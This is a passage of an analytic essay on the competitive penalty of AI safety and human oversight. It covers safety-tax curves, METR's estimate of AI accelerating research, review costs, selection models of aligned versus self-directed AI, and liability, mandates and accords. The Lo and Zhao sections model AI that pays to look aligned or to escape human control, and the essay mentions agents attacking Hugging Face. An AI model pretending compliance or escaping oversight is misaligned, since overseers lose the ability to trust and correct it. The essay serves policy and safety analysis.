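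A commenter on the post asked whether the "top" share of tasks meant the riskiest tasks or those given to the most capable models, and noted that developers already screen prompts for dangerous uses. The author replied that the approach was meant to make important work, such as handling a database for a nuclear weapons programme, more reliable, whereas existing classifiers mainly refuse hazardous requests. The author also acknowledged that the approach would fail if risk were spread widely across tasks.

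Better AI could spread the risk in that way. If the share of actions that need the expensive treatment rose from 0.1% to 1%, total cost would increase by 99% instead of 9.9%.

### A tax that varies with capability

Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *Safety tax functions*, offers a way to describe such changes. For each level of capability, a technology needs some level of safety to keep the danger within limits. If we measure both by the money or labour that developers have put into them so far, the safety tax is

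safety tax = total investment in safety ÷ total investment in capability

This covers everything developers spend to prevent danger, so it includes both the alignment tax and some of the human-oversight cost.

Cotton-Barratt distinguishes problems that people solve once from problems that keep coming back. Error-correcting codes solved the problem of noise in signals, and engineers can now apply them very cheaply. Computer security needs continual work because new systems bring new weaknesses. Many problems combine the two, with a large initial investment followed by a smaller permanent one. These made-up figures show how all three fit the same formula:

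| Investment in capability | Solution costs 10 once | Safety always costs 10% | Solution costs 10, plus 1% for upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 10% | 51% |
| 100 | 10% | 10% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10% | 2% |

How hard it is to maintain human oversight depends mainly on how high the penalty peaks, how suddenly the peak arrives, how long it lasts, and where the penalty then settles. A short peak can do more competitive damage than decades of a small permanent penalty. If the peak creates a growth gap of 0.5 for two years, restrained companies that started with half the market fall to 27%. A permanent gap of 0.01 would reduce them only to 38% after fifty years.

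The tax is also lower for a developer willing to accept more risk, so Cotton-Barratt draws a separate contour for each level of risk. When people understand a danger poorly, these contours may lie far apart, and two developers could disagree in good faith about whether the necessary tax is 5% or 500%.

### The case for a peak

*AI safety tax dynamics* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) argues that the safety tax for preventing an existential catastrophe peaks when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent, meaning somewhat better than people at research and strategic planning. Systems about as capable as people would struggle to build an independent base of power or their own leading AI laboratory. If one tried to steer an existing laboratory from inside, the laboratory's staff could look for it and would still control the computers.

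Strongly superintelligent AI might need little oversight because earlier systems would have worked out how to build minds that reason safely. Developers would also have had practice aligning AI, since moderately superintelligent systems would already have been dangerous enough to need aligning well.

In between, AI might automate research on capabilities much sooner than research on safety. Capabilities are easier to score automatically, and safety research may need a kind of philosophical judgement that AI acquires later. If the same balance between safety and capability results is needed throughout, then

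required tax = original tax × speed-up of capabilities research ÷ speed-up of safety research

If the original tax is 10%, speeding up capabilities research fourfold and safety research twofold would raise it to 20%. If the two speed-ups were swapped, the tax would fall to 5%.

Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that safety research could pull ahead instead, and that a new kind of AI might make existing safety methods obsolete. The curve could then have several peaks. The expected decline also depends on moderately superintelligent systems having done sound safety research, which is hard to count on if competition led developers to skimp during the peak.

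A low existential tax before the peak also doesn't mean a low competitive penalty. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were far from able to take over the world, but OpenAI still added costly monitoring and paused some training.

### The pace of AI research

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence on how quickly AI is speeding up its own development. METR's staff spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data, interviewed about 15 employees, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a speedup of around 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

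Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

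A fixed human delay costs more at a faster pace. Suppose each new model used to take 12 months of work, followed by one month in which people reviewed the results and development stopped:

| Pace compared with before | Months of work per model | Speed lost to a one-month review |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 12 | 8% |
| 1.3 times | 9.2 | 10% |
| 2 times | 6 | 14% |
| 3 times | 4 | 20% |
| 10 times | 1.2 | 45% |

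A doubling therefore nearly doubles the penalty for a fixed review, though the penalty is still far below the 91% loss in the first table. The effect could be larger in a close race. In Greenblatt's example, where either company may lead by up to three months, company B has a one-in-three chance of finishing first if it spends a month on alignment work. If both companies worked twice as fast, the maximum lead would shrink to 1.5 months, and a month's delay would reduce B's chance to one in six. If AI also halved the time needed for alignment work, B's chance would return to one in three.

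Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the researchers themselves must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Capabilities depend on both better algorithms and more computing power. If AI sped up only algorithmic progress, that progress had to become two to three times faster to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of this factor, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because new ideas get harder to find, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12.

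If *k* for research labour is already ten, a review with *h* at 0.1 halves the speed of that labour. But under Cotra's assumptions, this would slow progress in algorithms by only 29%, because experiments also need computing power. Overall progress would slow by a little under a quarter. Limits on computing power therefore reduce the penalty for human review, even inside a company where AI does much of the research.

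The assessment doesn't show how fast Anthropic would progress without people. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although researchers saw "signs of life". The company doubled its pace with people still in charge of its main decisions, so keeping them in charge is compatible with very fast progress.

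### Delays that every company shares

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects on society more than progress in capabilities will. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. But if every company has to wait for the same hospitals, courts or customers, a company that also waits for its own reviewers loses less by comparison. Let *b* be the shared delay, as a fraction of the time a person would have needed for the task. The loss is then

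speed lost to review = *h* ÷ (*b* + *h* + 1 ÷ *k*)

Kapoor and colleagues give the example of new medicines, which AI may help to discover but which must still go through years of clinical trials. Suppose discovery would take people four years, AI does it 100 times as fast, and a company spends a month reviewing the AI's proposal. If discovery were the whole job, the review would reduce the company's speed by 68%. If every company also has to run six years of trials, the reduction is 1.4%.

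That protection might not last. Kapoor and colleagues want society to find ways to speed up drug testing. If reform cut the trials to six months, the loss from the same review would rise to 13%, because shortening a delay that every company faces makes each company's own delays matter more.

Evidence from programming suggests that some bottlenecks are weaker than expected. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, examined Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming the code was as good as before, Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, though some colleagues disagreed. A reader of Kwa's post pointed out that if other work took half of researchers' time and were a strict bottleneck, code output could at most double. So either the other work was not such a strict limit,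 or much of the extra code added little. One commenter described testing more product ideas at lower cost but finding good ones about as often as before.

METR found no bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's progress from accelerating further, although Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. In their early tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading agents produced. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks at one company, so it can be right even if change elsewhere is slow. The penalty for human review would then rise first among AI developers and much later in medicine.

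### The trend of each cost

The alignment tax has fallen where developers can measure it, as with the classifiers whose overhead dropped to about 1%. It will probably keep falling while people or trusted monitors can judge the results. Once they can't, its direction depends largely on whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research. The gap Kapoor and colleagues describe is concerning because much safety research is open-ended and hard to score.

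The cost of human oversight rises as AI improves for any company that keeps reviewing a fixed share of its AI's actions. A company can hold its spending steady by reviewing plans, sampling actions and using automated monitors, but this only sometimes keeps the oversight effective. Effective oversight is therefore probably getting more expensive, even where companies spend less on reviewers.

The autonomy premium is the most likely to keep growing. Suppose an AI restricted to advice does half of a job and a person does the rest. Compared with letting the AI do the whole job, the company loses 33% of its speed at *k* = 2, 82% at *k* = 10 and 98% at *k* = 100. No trial has isolated the premium at any level of capability, so this growth is an inference from the arithmetic. The premium also comes from confining AI to advice, and a company can mostly avoid it by letting the AI act within limits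 that people set.

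## Rewards, rules and agreements that cancel the penalty

Even a growing penalty need not eliminate restraint, because selection acts on whatever is left of the penalty after any rewards:

net growth gap = growth lost to restraint − growth gained from rewards that rivals don't get

If oversight takes two percentage points off a company's yearly growth and loyal customers add two back, the company keeps its market share. The reward has to go specifically to that company. If a careful developer raises public trust in AI generally, its careless rivals benefit just as much, and it remains as far behind them as before.

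### How large a reward has to be

Lo and Zhao calculate the required reward in a model of selection among AI systems. Their unit is a fixed amount of computing power that runs one copy of a model, and whatever a copy earns pays for more copies in the next cycle of training and deployment. A self-directed copy spends everything on multiplying. An aligned copy gives up a fraction *c* to provide a service to humans, so *c* acts as the competitiveness penalty. People give a reward *B* to the copies they judge to be aligned, and their judgement is right with probability *s*. If a self-directed copy without rewards grows by 1, then:

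growth of an aligned copy = 1 − *c* + *sB*

growth of a self-directed copy = 1 + (1 − *s*)*B*

Selection favours full alignment when aligned copies grow at least as fast, which requires

(2*s* − 1) × *B* ≥ *c*

With a penalty of 0.1, the required reward depends heavily on how well people can tell the two kinds of AI apart:

| Accuracy (*s*) | Reward needed (*B*) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.125 |
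| 75% | 0.20 |
| 60% | 0.50 |
| 50% | No reward is enough |

At 75% accuracy and a reward of 0.2, an aligned copy receives 0.15 on average and a self-directed copy receives 0.05 by mistake. The difference of 0.1 just covers the penalty. At 50% accuracy people are guessing, so both kinds receive the same amount on average and a larger reward does not help offset the penalty.

### Help after a failure

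In the model, alignment can survive without regular rewards if people help AI systems recover from failures. Copies of one AI model share the same weights and infrastructure, so a single fault can disable all of them. If people mostly restore the copies that have served them, alignment works like insurance. A lineage (all the copies that share a policy, such as a model family) grows fastest in normal times if none of its copies is aligned, but it may lose nearly everything in a failure.

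Selection then favours a mixture in which the aligned share is at most *p* ÷ *c*, where *p* is the chance of a failure in each cycle. With a 2% chance of failure and a 10% penalty, at most a fifth of the AI's activity is aligned. Even that requires perfect accuracy and an AI that can't restore itself. With the same chance of failure and penalty, the aligned share falls to zero if accuracy is 85.5% or lower, or if the AI's capacity to recover by itself reaches about 20% of what humans can provide.

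An AI population could cross that 20% line just by growing if the amount of human help stays fixed, because each copy would get less of it. If each copy's own capacity starts at 5% of the human help available to it, the population would cross the line after growing slightly more than fourfold.

The insurance also assumes that copies of a model act independently. If they all do the same thing in each cycle, the lineage can't contain a mixture of behaviours, and selection favours either full alignment or none. Full alignment loses, under Lo and Zhao's formula for this case, once the AI's capacity to recover exceeds about 0.6% of the human capacity. Copies of one model probably behave alike in many situations, so the insurance looks fragile.

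### When the rewards stop

Alignment established through human control can later erode. Suppose people stop restricting self-directed AI, offer no rewards and help every AI equally after a failure. With a penalty of 5% per cycle, fully aligned AI shrinks relative to fully self-directed AI by a factor of 0.95 in each normal cycle. After 50 such cycles, the ratio of aligned to self-directed AI falls to 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, of its starting value. If the two began with equal shares, aligned AI would have about 7% of the total.

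Alignment can also erode very slowly. In an appendix, Lo and Zhao simulate populations in which people penalise self-directed AI and reward aligned AI for 40 cycles, then stop both. Over the next 50 cycles, the average aligned share stayed at 87% or higher in all three cases, although selection was pushing it towards 48%, 38% and 20%. The median time to get within five percentage points of those values ranged from 600 to 2,200 cycles. Erosion was slower here because people still favoured aligned copies after failures, and because the earlier penalties had left few of the least aligned copies. Six hundred cycles would take 600 years with yearly releases and less than 12 years with weekly ones. A regulator who saw an aligned share of 87% after 50 cycles could easily mistake a slow decline for stability.

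Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as "theoretical conditions rather than quantitative forecasts", because nobody has good estimates of the quantities involved. They drew 400,000 combinations of values from wide ranges to see how often selection would favour enough alignment to keep the human population from shrinking. It did in 2.4% of the draws without regular rewards, 10.7% with a reward of 0.05 and 36.4% with a reward of 0.2. These percentages show how much a modest reward changes the result within the model, but they depend on the ranges chosen and aren't probabilities of real outcomes.

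### Domestication and the buyer under pressure

Boudry and Friederich doubt that Hendrycks's conclusion follows, and compare AI development to domestication. Farmers decide which animals breed, and have favoured docile ones. Developers and customers likewise decide which AI systems to copy, and can favour obedient ones. Developers can also foresee some effects of a change and redesign a system from scratch, whereas natural selection mostly works through small, blind variations. Boudry and Friederich therefore think that even ruthless competition between companies need not produce selfish AI, though they agree with Hendrycks that AI would be very dangerous if it went "feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

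In domestication, humans choose which traits to breed for, but they choose according to their needs, and some breeders needed fighting dogs. Similarly, a company that is losing customers may choose the AI that wins them back, even if its managers would prefer a more obedient one. The penalty for oversight still influences the choice even when humans make it. Regulation can change that choice, as in aviation, where airlines compete fiercely on price but must all follow the same safety rules.

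Lo and Zhao identify another weakness in human choice. Choosing carefully costs money and benefits people who don't pay for it. Suppose testing an AI system costs $100,000 and is worth $2 million to an industry of 200 equal buyers. If the benefit spreads evenly, each buyer gains $10,000, so none has a reason to pay for the test alone. If the buyers shared the cost, each would pay $500.

In the model, careful choosers die out if they get no extra benefit for themselves. Even with one, careful choosing can still fail to spread unless enough people already practise it, because the required reward is larger when fewer buyers are careful. If half of buyers identify aligned AI perfectly and the other half guess, overall accuracy is 75% and the required reward is 0.2. If only a quarter identify it perfectly and the rest guess, the required reward doubles to 0.4.

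### Penalties that favour pretence

People can also cancel the competitive penalty for restraint by punishing its absence. In Lo and Zhao's model, AI can respond to punishment by complying, by paying to look aligned, by paying to spread outside human control, or by carrying on as before. Suppose compliance costs 10% of growth, pretending costs 15% and escaping costs 20%. The range of punishments that makes compliance the best response then depends on how often people misjudge an AI:

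| Error rate | Smallest punishment that works | Largest that works |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11% of growth | No limit |
| 10% | 12% | 56% |
| 20% | 16% | 28% |
| 30% | None works | None works |

Heavy punishments can backfire because AI that complies is sometimes punished by mistake, while AI that successfully pretends to comply never is. If pretending is less of a disadvantage than complying, no punishment works at any error rate above zero.

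Human oversight in companies could easily fall into that last category. Approving work without reading it costs companies less than checking it, so a law that punishes only missing approvals would spread formal approval rather than effective oversight. Inspectors could make pretence harder by planting errors and seeing whether reviewers catch them.

### Liability, mandates and procurement

Legal instruments differ in which competitors they put on an equal footing:

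| Instrument | Whose penalty it equalises | Who stays outside |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Companies that courts can reach and that can afford to pay | Foreign companies beyond the courts' reach, companies with few assets, anyone whose harm nobody can trace |
| Mandatory oversight | Everyone who sells in the market the law covers | Sellers in other markets |
| Procurement rules | Bidders for the same contracts | Companies that sell only to other customers |
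| Agreements between states | Companies in the states that sign | Companies elsewhere, secret projects |

Liability makes carelessness more expensive. Suppose oversight costs a company $5 million a year and reduces the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident from 2% to 1%. If the company would have to pay for all the damage, oversight saves it $10 million a year on average. If victims could prove the cause only 40% of the time, the saving would be $4 million, less than oversight costs. A company with only $300 million to lose would save at most $3 million, which is also too little. Compulsory insurance could solve the problem of limited assets if insurers charged careful companies less. After an accident that ended human control, however, there might be no court to award damages.

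Courts and regulators also have to find out what happened. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of shared software, and has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. Uncertainty about what the law covers may be part of the reason. Unreported incidents lower *s* because they make careless companies look the same as careful ones.

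Mandatory oversight removes the penalty within the market it covers if foreign sellers have to comply too. A European company that reviews its AI's hiring decisions is at no disadvantage in Europe if every rival there must do the same. If the company also has to review decisions it makes for customers abroad, it still bears the full penalty against rivals there that don't have to.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes requiring developers of the most capable models to test for catastrophic risks, bring in external evaluators, and disclose results and incidents. Quartz (2026) reports that civil penalties would depend on a company's global revenue and rise with repeated violations. The formula for rewards also gives the minimum fine needed. If safeguards cost 2% of revenue and regulators judge companies correctly 90% of the time, the minimum is 2.5% of revenue. At 60% accuracy,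 it is 10%.

Raising fines for repeat violations helps protect careful companies from a regulator's mistakes. If the regulator misjudges one company in ten each year and its errors are independent, a careful company has a 0.1% chance of being wrongly found in violation three years in a row, while a careless one has a 73% chance of being caught all three years.

Achieving such accuracy would take work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that, in a similar proposal from OpenAI, the measurement methods, thresholds and institutions for assessing companies are much less developed than the plan to override other laws. Without the first three, a mandate may impose costs on every company and still fail to distinguish careful companies from careless ones.

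Procurement rules act as a reward whose strength depends on how much of a company's business they affect. Suppose a company has $1 billion in sales and safeguards would cost 2% of that, or $20 million. A $100 million government contract justifies the expense if the profit margin is 30% but not if it is 10%. If the company can sell a safeguarded version to the government alone, safeguards cost only $2 million and it will accept the contract at either margin, but its other customers get the version without them. A buyer can also favor companies without such limits, as the Pentagon did when it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk for keeping limits on the use of its model. In the reward formula, this resembles an accuracy below one half, which turns the reward into an additional penalty.

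### From one company to many states

The measures that companies and politicians proposed in autumn 2026 differ in how many competitors they would bind. The narrowest is Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Microsoft published it on 14 September as a set of boundaries for its in-house models (Gibson 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*). The 37-page draft is meant to guide development from 2027 (Revell 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*).

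The code applies only to Microsoft, so Microsoft would bear the whole penalty of following it. If 2% of customers' tasks could be finished only by working around a rule, Microsoft's models would fail those tasks while a less scrupulous rival's models completed them. Customers who would have to pay for damage caused by working around the rule might prefer that the models fail. A published code could also help these customers reward restraint, since outsiders can test whether the models follow it.

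Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord's four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent external auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this.

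If all six comply, the accord equalises the cost of these audits among them, but Microsoft and the Chinese developers are outside it. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, so a signatory that neglected its audits would face no legal penalty. President Trump called it "morally binding", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The accord also doesn't require companies to publish their audit results, so customers can't use them to decide which companies to reward.

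The accord doesn't limit speed, so it leaves in place the largest disadvantage of caution in a race. In Gan's race model, requiring every laboratory to use a quarter of its computing power for safety reduces the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 54% if the laboratories keep racing, and to 4% if a common rule also limits their speed.

Amodei's November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, addresses speed by suggesting that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei wants the federal government to apply his rules to all frontier AI companies, and that his proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. Such a law would equalise the penalty among the developers it covered. It would not cover foreign developers outside its jurisdiction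 or companies whose models fell below the threshold for "much stronger". A company might also avoid the wait by releasing several small improvements instead of one large one.

The wait of 60 to 90 days would set developers back by less than its full length, because they could keep working with their older models. If the new model would have doubled the speed of research, a developer using the old one for 90 days would make the progress it could have made in 45 days with the new one, so it would lose 45 days. If the new model would have made research only 20% faster, the loss would be 15 days. A developer three months ahead of its foreign rivals would still be ahead after one such delay in either case. At 45 days per generation, two delays would use up the whole lead unless the rivals slowed down too.

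Members of Congress had become more willing to regulate AI development by September, but McDaniel (2026) warned in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that regulation might not come quickly. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

An agreement between states could cover foreign developers that a national law misses. States that refused to sign could still overtake the signatories, after a time that depends on their starting share and the growth gap. Suppose states with 90% of the world's AI output sign, and restraint slows their growth by ten percentage points a year compared with the non-signatories. The non-signatories would then reach half of world output in 22 years. If the signatories could halve that growth advantage, for instance by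 refusing to sell them advanced chips, it would take 44 years.

Signatories also have to detect each other's cheating quickly. If a state secretly lets its developers gain one month on their rivals every three months, and inspectors take a year to discover the breach, the developers will be four months ahead by then.
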